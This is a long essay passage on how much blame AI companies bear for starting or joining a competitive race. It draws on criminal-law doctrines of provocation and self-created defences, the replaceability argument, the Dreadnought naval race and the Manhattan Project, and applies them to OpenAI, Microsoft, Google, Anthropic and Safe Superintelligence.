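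Jones was also deciding whether to punish a man for a homicide. He feared that under a looser test of causation, a truck driver who double-parked could be guilty of manslaughter if a passing car killed a pedestrian walking around the truck. That is a good reason for a strict test in criminal cases, but a weaker one for a strict test of moral blame, which can come in small amounts. Eagen pointed out that, by the majority's reasoning, Root would have been innocent even if the crash had killed the truck driver, who was not racing. Most of the people an AI accident would hurt are also outside the race. Iowa's test of foreseeability therefore seems the better guide for judging AI companies.

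### Microsoft's dare

In the AI race, Microsoft comes closest to a driver who issues a dare. When it presented the new Bing in February 2023, its CEO, Satya Nadella, announced that "the race starts today". In interviews that week, he called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search, said he hoped it would show that it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance". *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) quotes these interviews, including one in which he spoke of "a new race" in search.

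On Blomberg's account, people are to blame for another's act only as far as it reflects what they intended or foresaw, so it matters what Nadella was daring Google to do. If Omar had killed Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, Stringer would not be to blame for the brutality. Nadella seems to have wanted only a contest over search, but his staff's warnings about false answers gave him reason to expect mistakes from a company in a hurry. Google made one that same week, in a promotional video for Bard, and Bove reported that the error wiped more than $100 billion off the company's market value. Microsoft can thus share some of the blame for Google's haste, but much less for Google's choice of which checks to relax.

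Nadella later called his performance "exuberance" and spoke of perhaps raising Microsoft's share of the search market from 3% to 3.5%. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) reported this from his testimony in the antitrust case against Google. He was explaining why AI had not weakened Google's dominance of search, and a more boastful account would have helped Google in court, so it would be a mistake to read "exuberance" as regret for starting a race. The testimony shows that he had expected to win more users than he did, but it doesn't change what he was trying to provoke in February.

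When Emily Chang asked Pichai about the dancing remark in a 2024 interview, he said that one way to go wrong was to play to "someone else's dance music". If Google really was ignoring Microsoft, Nadella's dare had little effect. That would reduce Microsoft's share of the blame for what Google did, but it would not make issuing the dare any more responsible. The timing partly supports Pichai, since Google's code red came before the new Bing, but any chief executive would be reluctant to admit that a competitor had set his strategy.

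### What OpenAI could foresee

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it was closer to the driver who notices nothing. Its staff expected little of the product, so they had no obvious reason to expect panic at Google. But OpenAI had hurried the launch for fear of its rivals, so it knew it had competitors who might respond.

In the system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks and the work done to reduce them, OpenAI wrote that it feared racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. Before releasing the model on 14 March 2023, it asked expert forecasters how different release plans would affect this danger, which it called acceleration risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI wrote that concern about acceleration was one reason it had spent eight months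 on safety work before the launch, but it did not wait the further six months.

This is unusually direct evidence that a developer foresaw its effect on a race. OpenAI was like the driver who expects the chase, and it had looked into how to make the chase less likely. The forecast does not prove that OpenAI should have waited, because predicting what would reduce acceleration does not settle whether the reduction was worth six months without GPT-4. OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental and noted that quiet publicity may achieve little when the public can easily use a new capability. Google had been hurrying since December, so part of the reaction would have come without GPT-4.

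Blame depends on what a company could have known as well as on what it knew. By the spring of 2023 any large developer could have guessed that an impressive release would hurry its competitors, so a company that avoided the question was negligent, even if it could say that it had foreseen nothing. OpenAI deserves some credit for facing the question, and it may seem unfair that asking it and publishing the answer makes the company look worse. But OpenAI cannot claim surprise, so it has to explain why releasing GPT-4 in March was worth the acceleration that its forecasters expected.

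### How this differs from ordinary competition

Companies try to make their rivals respond all the time. A supermarket that cuts the price of milk expects the shop across the road to do the same, and may boast when it does. Customers benefit, and nobody thinks the supermarket has done wrong. Provoking a competitor is therefore not enough to make a company blameworthy.

Foreseeing that a competitor will behave badly isn't enough either. A woman may open a restaurant even if she knows that the owner next door will start buying cheap, unsafe meat to keep up. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, gives a comparable example from criminal law, in which a man paints his house a colour that so upsets his neighbour that the neighbour attacks him. Some American statutes, read literally, would deny the painter the right to defend himself because he "provoked" the attack.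 Robinson thinks this is plainly wrong, since the painter did nothing blameworthy.

The initiator's move is wrong only if at least two further conditions hold. The expected response must endanger people who are not taking part, and the move must be hard to justify given that danger, either because its benefits are too small or because a less provocative move would have brought most of them. Suppose the restaurant owner could open a month later, after the food inspector's visit, and lose almost nothing. If she opens early because she enjoys watching her neighbour panic, she shares the blame when his customers fall ill.

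Ordinary competition is usually harmless because outside checks, such as food inspections, limit how a business can respond to a rival. A restaurant facing a new competitor is therefore more likely to lower its prices than its hygiene standards. Chatbots in early 2023 faced few comparable checks, and a developer could not assume that the law would stop its rivals from cutting corners.

Nadella's taunts about dancing do badly by this standard, because people could have used the new Bing just as well without them. But the taunts probably added little to the pressure that Bing itself created. The launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are harder to judge, because they benefited millions of people. Anyone who blames OpenAI for Google's reaction has to show that a later or quieter release would have kept most of those benefits and also reduced the haste. The forecast is some evidence of this for GPT-4.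 There is much less evidence for ChatGPT, which OpenAI had hardly advertised.

### Pleading the race as an excuse

Criminal lawyers have long argued about whether people can use a defence when they helped create the conditions for it. The best-known American rules are in the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers, judges and scholars, completed in 1962. Many states have adopted parts of it. Three of its sections are relevant to a participant in an AI race who pleads pressure from rivals.

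| Defence | When it normally applies | When a defendant who helped to create the situation loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Duress, section 2.09(2) | Threats of force made the defendant commit the crime | Completely, after recklessly entering a situation where such threats were probable; after entering it negligently, only for crimes of negligence |
| Necessity, section 3.02(2) | The crime prevented a greater harm | After recklessly or negligently causing the emergency, only for crimes that require no more fault than that |
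| Self-defence with deadly force, section 3.04(2)(b)(i) | The defendant faced a deadly attack | After provoking the attack in the same encounter, in order to kill or seriously injure the attacker |

No AI company could plead self-defence or duress in court merely because a rival had launched a product, but as moral analogies the two defences give very different results for an initiator. Under the self-defence rule, OpenAI would keep its excuse, because it did not launch ChatGPT in order to have a reason for racing. Under the duress rule, it might lose the excuse just for entering a business where pressure to cut corners was probable. The duress rule would apply equally to late entrants, since a company that started building frontier models in 2024 knew about that pressure when it entered, even though it did not create the race.

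Robinson criticizes the Code for these inconsistencies. The section on necessity mentions only defendants who were reckless or negligent, with the odd result that someone who started a forest fire on purpose would apparently keep a defence that a careless person would partly lose. Robinson also finds it unclear what the defendant must be at fault about. Suppose a camper van with a defective muffler starts a forest fire, and the driver then burns a farmer's field as a firebreak to save a town. The driver might have been careless about the muffler, the chance of a spark, the chance that a spark would start a fire, or the chance that the fire would reach a town and make the firebreak necessary. Some of these faults are much worse than others.

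An AI developer's "fault in starting the race" is just as vague. The developer might have been careless about whether its product was ready, whether rivals would notice it, whether they would respond by weakening their tests, or whether it would then have to weaken its own. OpenAI may have been careless about ChatGPT's false answers without being careless about how Google would react. A critic who says a developer cannot use the race as an excuse needs to show that it was at fault over one of the later steps, such as the weakening of its rivals' tests or its own.

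Robinson proposes that the law stop taking the defence away. If burning the field really was the best way to save the town, the driver was right to burn it, however the fire began. Punishing him would give him a reason to let the town burn. It would also mean, strangely, that a neighbour who helped him burn the field would be justified while he would not. Robinson would instead hold him liable for the earlier act, according to what he intended or knew at the time about its later effects. A man who started the forest fire so that he could burn his enemy's field would be guilty of intentionally destroying the field. If he knew only that he might have to burn it, he would be guilty of destroying it recklessly.

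The same reasoning can apply to two AI developers, A and B, each about to sell an AI agent to hospitals. If both test their agents fully, the chance of a serious accident that year is 1%. In January, A could launch its first agent with a large publicity campaign or wait until spring. Its staff warn that there is a 60% chance that an early launch will make B abandon most of its testing. A launches anyway, and B does so. By June, hospitals are about to buy B's agent. A has a better one but needs three more months to test it. If A waits, most hospitals will buy from B, and the chance of a serious accident will be 10%. If A releases its new agent immediately, many hospitals will buy that instead, and the chance will be 4%.

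A should release its agent in June, because a 4% risk is better than a 10% risk. Telling A that it has forfeited its excuse would make an accident more likely, and patients would suffer for A's earlier mistake. But A can still be blamed for what it did in January. Given what its staff had told it, launching early meant an expected risk of 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 1%, or 2.8%, instead of 1%. A knowingly added 1.8 percentage points of risk, and how much blame it deserves for this depends on what it hoped to gain. It would deserve much more if it had wanted B to skip its tests, but it would not be to blame for B's reaction if it had no reason to expect it.

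The defence for June depends on the numbers being right, and A has a motive to get them wrong. If hospitals would use A's agent alongside B's instead of replacing it, the early release might raise the risk to 13%, and A would have no defence even if it had done nothing wrong in January. The defence also requires A to have looked for a better option than the two choices. If showing the hospitals its evidence about B's agent would have cut the risk to 2%, A was not justified in making a choice that left it at 4%.

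The June release, a response to B, may also frighten a third developer, C, into cutting its own tests. A has to count that effect before deciding that the release is justified. Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, argues that the problem disappears once we judge a person's culpability separately each time he acts, because he can be guilty of an earlier act and innocent in a later one. For a company that keeps hurrying, this means that every release needs its own justification. The pressure of the race may justify one release, but it doesn't remove the blame for an earlier one that helped create that pressure.

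Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that courts and legislators usually bar a defence that the defendant contrived, on the ground that he has unclean hands, while most criminal theorists would, like Robinson, grant the defence and punish the contriving. A bar is simple and discourages people from setting up their own excuses. But Robinson's approach is better when outsiders are in danger, because they gain if the initiator still does the least dangerous thing.

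### What a provocateur loses

Ferzan (2013), in *Provocateurs*, disagrees with Robinson about self-defence. She thinks that a person who knowingly and without justification provokes an attack on himself gives up the right to fight back, even though the attack is still wrong. If a man taunts a stranger until the stranger comes at him with a knife, for example, the man may not shoot him. But the driver in the forest fire case keeps his justification, because he is saving the townspeople and not himself.

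Her distinction separates two pleas that AI companies often make together. One is a plea of self-protection against a rival, such as "We had to hurry or Google would have taken our customers." An initiator that knowingly provoked the rival without good reason has little right to make this plea, for much the same reason as the man who taunted the stranger. The other is a plea on behalf of outsiders, such as "We had to hurry or the public would have depended on a more dangerous system." The initiator can still make this plea if it is true, because the outsiders did nothing to forfeit their protection.

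Ferzan also discusses the film *Death Wish*, whose hero poses as an easy victim so that muggers will attack him and he can shoot them. She argues that he is not justified, even though each shooting might look like self-defence on its own, because he has made himself a vigilante and taken over the work of the state. A company that stirred up a race in order to present itself as the only safe developer would be in a similar position. There is no good evidence that any company has done this on purpose, but the possibility is a reason to be wary when a company's excuse for racing becomes more convincing as its rivals behave worse.

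A person who started a fight can usually regain the right of self-defence by withdrawing and making this clear to the opponent, as Ferzan explained to TalksOnLaw, a legal education site. Allbee treated withdrawal from a street race similarly. It could count in McFadden's favour only if Sulgrove had known of it in time to slow down, and at most 13 seconds passed between the two hilltops where McFadden claimed to have stopped racing. An AI developer that slows down in private therefore does little to repair the harm of having provoked a rival. The rival has to know about the slowdown early enough to change its plans.

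An initiator may also have a duty to try to stop the race it started. Robinson notes that, under the Model Penal Code, someone who starts a fire and knows that it endangers lives commits an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to put it out. This applies even if the person started the fire innocently, so a similar duty could apply to OpenAI without first settling whether it was to blame for what it did in 2022. But the duty extends only to reasonable steps, and no single company can end a race the way a person can sometimes put out a fire.

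### Whether the follower's excuse improves

The initiator can deserve more blame without the followers deserving less. Blomberg, like Zimmerman before him, rejects the view that there is a fixed amount of blame, so that a larger share for one person leaves less for the others. Blomberg calls this the "pie model". If two people separately persuade Omar to kill Mouzone, Omar is no less guilty than if only one had. Google's decision to lower its bar for toxicity and misinformation should likewise be judged by Google's own reasons for it, whatever we conclude about OpenAI.

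The follower may still have the better excuse, because it did not create the pressure and the rules about self-created conditions therefore don't count against it. In December 2022, Google could truthfully say that another company's product was threatening its main business. That is a fair excuse for moving staff and working long hours, but a weaker one for accepting a lower standard of safety, since the people who bore the extra risk had done nothing to Google. An initiator under the same threat would have the same difficulty, and would also have to explain its part in creating the pressure.

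If an initiator exaggerates its progress to frighten a follower, the follower may deserve less blame for hurrying, because it acts on a false belief that it did not choose. Blomberg accepts that Omar might be less to blame if Stringer had lied to him about the murder. But it is the deception that would reduce the blame, and only slightly if the follower could easily have checked the claim.

The follower's excuse also weakens as it makes provocative moves of its own. When Google hurried in 2022, it could say it was responding to pressure it had done little to create, but it could not say the same when it released Gemini 3 in 2025. A company that only responded to its rivals, and kept its safety standards while doing so, would keep its excuse for longer.

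## The defence that someone else would have done it

A developer can admit that its launch provoked its rivals and still reply that somebody else would soon have provoked them instead. Arms exporters have long made a similar reply. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said that Britain could close its defence industry, but that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" would be the result. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes him. For an AI launch, this replaceability defence runs:

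1. If this developer had not made the move, another would have made the same one.
2. The other developer would have made it about as soon.
3. The other developer would have been no more careful.
4. So the move made no moral difference.

The idea is most familiar from career advice. 80,000 Hours' *The replaceability effect* considers whether it is wrong to become a banker if banking is harmful. If one applicant turns down the job, another will often take it, so each banker does much less harm than the industry's total might suggest. For some jobs it is safe to assume that someone else will step in, because an employer with a vacancy wants to fill it. But a company that starts a race is not filling a vacancy, so another company won't necessarily take its place. A rival might have the technology and still wait, or it might launch something that the public ignores, as Meta did with BlenderBot.

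Todd (2012) argues in *Which ethical careers make a difference* that, even for jobs, comparing one person with one replacement is too simple, because there is a chain of replacements. Launches have chains of consequences too. If Google had released the first popular chatbot, OpenAI and Microsoft would probably have hurried to answer it, but Google would not have been panicking about its search business. A race would still have followed, but it might have been calmer.

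### Broken windows and stolen beans

Suppose Ann and Ben both throw stones at a shop window. Ann's stone breaks the glass, and Ben's flies through the empty frame a moment later. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because Ann's throw broke the window before Ben's could. If both stones hit at the same moment, and either would have been enough, the breakage is overdetermined. In both cases the window would have broken without Ann, but it would be absurd to conclude that she didn't break it. When the stones hit together, the same reasoning would imply that neither of them broke it.

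A company that launches first is therefore causally responsible for the reactions to its launch, even if a rival was about to launch too. The replaceability defence can at most remove blame, on the ground that nobody ended up worse off. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover thought that most people would be reluctant to take this kind of argument very seriously. But he also thought it very hard to challenge, especially for anyone who judges decisions mainly or wholly by their consequences. If Ben is certain to throw his stone, the shopkeeper gains nothing when Ann puts hers down.

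Glover discussed this defence alongside other arguments about acts that seem too small to matter. His best-known example, still taught in courses such as Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), is about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of a hundred baked beans. Each bandit takes one bowl, so each has plainly harmed somebody. The next week, each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit thinks he has done no harm, but the villagers still have no lunch. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a fraction of that harm.

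That is a good way to think about a race in which many companies each add a little pressure. It helps less with replaceability, because a bandit who stays at home saves every villager a bean, while Ann saves the shopkeeper nothing.

William MacAskill discussed replaceability in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). A critic of his, writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, objects that there is no moral limit to what the idea could justify. The critic argues that it might even justify working for the Nazis to do the job less well than a keener recruit. When all the premises of the defence are true, people who judge only by outcomes have to accept it, while people who think it wrong in itself to take part in a serious wrong will still reject it. Both groups can reject it for many AI launches, because the premise about timing is often false.

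### Causing a race and hastening it

Suppose a race was certain to happen, but one developer's launch started it 12 months before a rival would have. "It would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse for bringing the race forward. Murder is wrong partly because of the years it takes from the victim, even though every victim would have died eventually.

Starting a race a year early leaves less time to prepare. If dangerous systems arrive five years after the race begins, they will also arrive a year earlier. A regulator that starts work this January and needs six years to write and test its rules would have finished just in time, but will now finish a year late.

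An early launch reduces some kinds of preparation by less, because a race also makes people take the danger more seriously. Suppose 100 researchers work on safety before the race and 500 once it has begun. With the early launch, they do 5 × 500 = 2,500 researcher-years of work before the dangerous systems arrive. Without it, they would have had an extra year at the old rate, which would bring the total to 2,600. The launch removes a sixth of the calendar time but only about 4% of the research. The public also gets the benefits of the technology a year sooner, which may be worth something even to those who wanted more time.

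The developer cannot know exactly what its rivals would have done, and a small chance of a long delay can matter more than a large chance of a short one. Suppose there was an 80% chance that a rival would have made a similar launch six months later, and a 20% chance that nobody would have done so for three years. The expected delay is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 36 = 12 months, so the developer's launch would have removed a year of expected delay even though a rival would very probably have launched within six months.

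### Would someone else have launched a ChatGPT?

The best evidence that a rival to ChatGPT was on its way is what the engineer Blake Lemoine and, later, Pichai said about Google's plans. But Google fired Lemoine in 2022, so he may not have known its later plans, and Pichai has an interest in suggesting that Google was not far behind.

Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Google's vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, told the Associated Press that Google did not want to let people produce material in bulk without controls, "not at this stage", and that it would not be responsible for Google to be "the people driving that" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). Google had instead invited several writers, including the novelist Robin Sloan, to test a writing assistant based on LaMDA. Anthropic was also holding back its chatbot, Claude.

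Ghahramani's remarks may overstate Google's caution, because companies like to sound responsible. But he made them before Google needed to explain why OpenAI had beaten it, so they are better evidence of its attitude than what its executives said afterwards. The remarks are also consistent with a later release by Google. It did not want to go first, but a company in that position may well follow a competitor even if it is unlikely to start the race itself.

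Google opened Bard to users less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, but by then it had moved staff and shortened reviews. Without ChatGPT, it would presumably have taken longer. OpenAI was planning to release GPT-4 early in 2023 in any case, so ChatGPT may have brought the race forward by only a few months. This does not show that someone else would have started the race, because if it had begun in March instead of November, OpenAI would still have started it.

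The replacement's caution would have depended on which company it was. Google would probably have kept stricter checks if it had chosen when to launch. Meta withdrew its public demo of Galactica after three days, which gives little reason to think it would have taken more care than OpenAI. A developer that expects to be safer than its replacement may even see that expectation as a reason to go first.

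Even without OpenAI, a popular chatbot would very likely have appeared by the end of 2023, but there is little reason to think that another company would have released one in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The defence therefore reduces what OpenAI is responsible for without removing it. The chatbot race would probably have happened anyway, but OpenAI started it some months earlier, perhaps as much as a year, and its main rival entered in more of a hurry than it otherwise would have.

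### HMS Dreadnought

The defence is easier to test on a warship, because historians know when rival navies built theirs. Britain was already the leading naval power when it launched the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in February 1906. The ship had ten 12-inch guns, where a typical battleship had four, and its turbines drove it at about 21 knots. It made all existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own large fleet. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, complained in 1908 that Britain hadn't needed such ships, since "nobody else was at that time building them". Papers Past's *Cost of Armaments* (1908) is a newspaper report of the speech.

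Lloyd George, who wanted to spend less on the navy, was not quite right. The historian John Abbatiello writes in *Dreadnought, HMS* (1914-1918-online, 2016) that the Admiralty knew of American, Italian and Japanese plans for "all big gun" battleships and wanted to get ahead of them. Japan began building the *Satsuma*, which was meant to carry twelve 12-inch guns, five months before Britain began the *Dreadnought*. But a shortage of these guns left the *Satsuma* with only four, and she did not enter service until March 1910. The United States began building its first two all-big-gun battleships in December 1906 and finished them in early 1910.

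Somebody else would therefore have built a ship of this kind, but noticeably later. Britain was 14 months ahead of the Americans counting from the start of building, and about three years ahead counting from completion. The gap is only an estimate of how long British restraint would have delayed such a ship, because the *Dreadnought* may have affected the American schedule. The American ships were also slower, and the naval historian Wright notes that the *Dreadnought*'s combination of speed and new technologies was unique. Germany was measuring its fleet against Britain's, so it might also have felt less need to answer an American ship.

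Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), in 1914-1918-online, traces the race to German navy bills of 1898 and 1900, which aimed at two large German warships for every three British ones. Britain then initiated a sharp escalation with the *Dreadnought*. Germany adopted the new type in its 1906 bill, which provided for three large ships a year, and raised the rate to four in 1908.

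Historians disagree about why Britain built HMS Dreadnought. According to Ross (2010), in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Arthur Marder, whose work dominated the subject for decades, saw the ship as part of a response to Germany and as more or less inevitable, since other powers had similar plans. Charles Fairbanks, Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert later argued instead that the head of the navy, Admiral Sir John Fisher, was trying to defend a global empire with less money, and that he cared more about submarines and fast, lightly armoured battlecruisers. If they are right, fear that a rival would build the first such battleship was at most part of his reason. Ross thinks Fairbanks went too far in dismissing foreign competition, because Fisher must have known about the Italian and American proposals published in 1903.

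Brooks (2007), in *Dreadnought: Blunder, or Stroke of Genius?*, notes that Britain had previously reacted to other countries' innovations instead of leading with its own. As Ross summarizes the argument, Brooks accepts that ships like the *Dreadnought* may have been inevitable, but thinks Britain could safely have built one more generation of the older type. If a rival had then produced something better, Britain's superior shipyards could have caught up quickly. Britain would have benefited from waiting because it would have delayed the escalation.

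Ross replies that Britain had already ordered its first battlecruisers, so there was little point in building more slow ships of the old type. He accepts that the navy was far enough ahead, in theory, to stop building battleships for a while. But there was an outcry when the Admiralty dropped a single battleship from its 1906–07 programme, and shipyards needed steady orders to maintain their capacity. These are serious reasons, but they concern domestic politics and industry, so they do little to support the claim that another navy was about to do the same thing. Fisher also had the *Dreadnought* built in little more than a year, instead of the usual two. Ross suggests that he may have hoped to stun rivals into hesitating over their own programmes, though if so, he misjudged Germany.

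Some historians of the Royal Navy now doubt that Germany mattered much to British policy. Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, strongly disagrees. He argues that Admiral Tirpitz, who planned the German fleet, wanted a race in numbers only, because he thought Britain could neither afford nor crew the 90 battleships it would need against 60 German ones. Britain made it a race in quality too, with ships that kept getting bigger, faster and better armed. By August 1914 it had ordered 32 battleships of the new kind, and it stationed them all facing Germany. This is good evidence of British policy by 1914, but weaker evidence of Fisher's intentions in 1905. Bönker thinks Germany became a primary concern only after its bills of 1906 and 1908.

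A few more years' delay might not have done much good. Bönker thinks the attempts at an arms agreement, including a British minister's visit to Berlin in 1912, could never have succeeded because neither side would accept a disadvantage. Britain also kept its lead. By Abbatiello's count, it had 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers when war broke out, to Germany's 17. Much of the harm from hastening the change may therefore have been financial, since both countries had to start replacing their fleets sooner.

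### If every racer can use it

Suppose three developers are about to launch, and each can truthfully say that the other two would have started the race without it. If the defence works, none of them is to blame for the race. That conclusion is mistaken, because there would have been no race if all three had waited.

One way to answer this defence is to consider the developers together. The outcome depended on what they did as a group, so each shares responsibility for it. A developer that had no way to make the others wait deserves less blame, because only the group could have prevented the outcome. But it could still have proposed an agreement, or told the others that it would wait if they did. Its readiness to launch also helped to give the others their excuse, since each developer can call itself replaceable only because others are ready to launch.

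Using the defence can have consequences of its own. According to Pomona College's notes on Glover, people might rationalize terrible behaviour if they came to believe that their acts made no difference. Keeping the idea secret from all but a few people could prevent this, but that is hardly practical for companies that use the defence in public. Glover also thought that acts of moral independence help to create a climate with less social pressure. A developer that openly waits may make waiting easier for the others, and this effect should count when judging whether its restraint made a difference.

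The defence is stronger for a follower than for a leader. A follower that releases a product much like one already on sale can plausibly say that it hardly changed the timing. A leader that releases something its rivals cannot yet build will find this harder to argue, because they would have needed longer to do it. If it has told investors that it is a year ahead, it also cannot easily claim to critics that somebody else was about to launch the same thing.

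## Founding a safety-focused company in order to compete

Replaceability can also be a reason for joining a race. If somebody will build advanced AI whatever happens, a person who worries about it might do more good by building it carefully than by staying out. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both reasoned roughly like this, and Safe Superintelligence, a smaller company that opened in 2024, offers a variant. The founding argument runs:

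1. Somebody will build advanced AI, with or without this company.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who builds it.
3. Only a company at or near the frontier has much influence over how the technology develops.
4. The company would add less danger by speeding up the race than it would remove through its influence.
5. So founding the company makes the world safer.

A developer who uses the replaceability defence claims only to have made no difference, while a founder who uses this argument claims to have made things better. Amodei accepts that standard. In November 2026 he wrote that Anthropic could lower the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

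### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. Their exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts.

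By June the mission was "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". In a November email that OpenAI has also published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

Altman spent two sentences on the idea that nobody could stop AI, but the founders worried much more about who would control it. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was a rival, so his description is weak evidence of what DeepMind intended. The following year Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's other founders, emailed Musk to object to his demand for control of OpenAI, which they thought could let him become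 a dictator. In the email, which Tech Emails lists among the trial exhibits, they said they too feared that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

If concentrated power is the main danger, another competitor may be good in itself. Brockman suggested this in March 2016 in a draft answer for *Wired*, writing that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". Adding a competitor to the race was therefore something OpenAI's founders partly wanted, even if critics object to it. But rivals that keep each other in check also push each other to move faster, and the early emails show little sign that the founders weighed this drawback.

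OpenAI's founders noticed the rivalry with DeepMind immediately. Brockman had hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards humanity winning instead of any one company. On the day of the launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had recruited, and he asked Musk whether he could raise their pay. OpenAI gave each recruit another $100,000 a year and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. By February, Musk was writing that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". Competing for researchers does not necessarily make anyone less careful, but OpenAI had stopped being neutral within three months of its launch.

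Musk later sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of abandoning the mission to benefit humanity and turning the organization into a for-profit company. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The unanimous verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because the verdict was based on the filing deadline, it did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose.

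### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued for building large models mainly because they thought safety research needed them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, in which case researchers without such systems could make little progress on them. Some safety methods also work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from its own criticism of its answers, guided by written principles. And if large models did turn out to be very dangerous, someone would need to study them to prove it. Anthropic added that buying access to another company's model was not enough, because work such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires developing the model oneself.

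Anthropic acknowledged what it called "a difficult trade-off". Safety research on large models might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. The company mostly kept its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up AI progress. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It offered Claude to customers only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

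Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is good evidence that it took acceleration seriously, because the young company gave up the chance to be first with a product that proved very popular. The decision probably delayed the chatbot race by some months. But it did not lead rivals to hold back too, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

Amodei puts more weight on influence over other companies. In the race to the top, Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its good practices attract employees and customers its rivals want. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can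 build unsafe AI".

Safe Superintelligence comes closer to the plan that Amodei rejects. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company announced on its website that it would "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", and that its business model protected it from short-term commercial pressure. According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, Sutskever told Bloomberg that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. In late 2025, according to The Decoder, he still said that the company wanted to avoid the "rat race" of putting products on the market.

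The company has so far kept out of that race. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) noted in July that it had released no notable models or research papers, although it had raised more than $7 billion and was about to get roughly ten times as much computing power from Nvidia. Because it has no customers or products, it has less reason to cut testing short and is unlikely to cause a panic like Google's in 2022. But it still competes for chips and researchers, and it intends to build superintelligence quickly. It has published almost nothing that other companies could copy, so nearly all of the good it could do depends on succeeding before they do.

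SSI's isolation may not last. In a November 2025 podcast, Sutskever said that "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan", even for a company that went straight for superintelligence. Marketing AI Institute treats the remark as a retreat from the company's original promise. The retreat may be justified, since releasing a system in stages lets people find its faults more safely. The following August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close.

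### The German bomb

Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project fits the founding argument better than he may have intended. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In the summer of 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger. His fear was reasonable, because German chemists had just discovered fission, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists and had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

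But Germany never had a programme comparable to the American one, which employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists continued with a small research effort, mostly to build a reactor.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the Allied work because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's head, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He left the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Most of his colleagues stayed. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan,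 and a few feared for their careers. Szilard stayed too, but in July 1945 he organized a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender.

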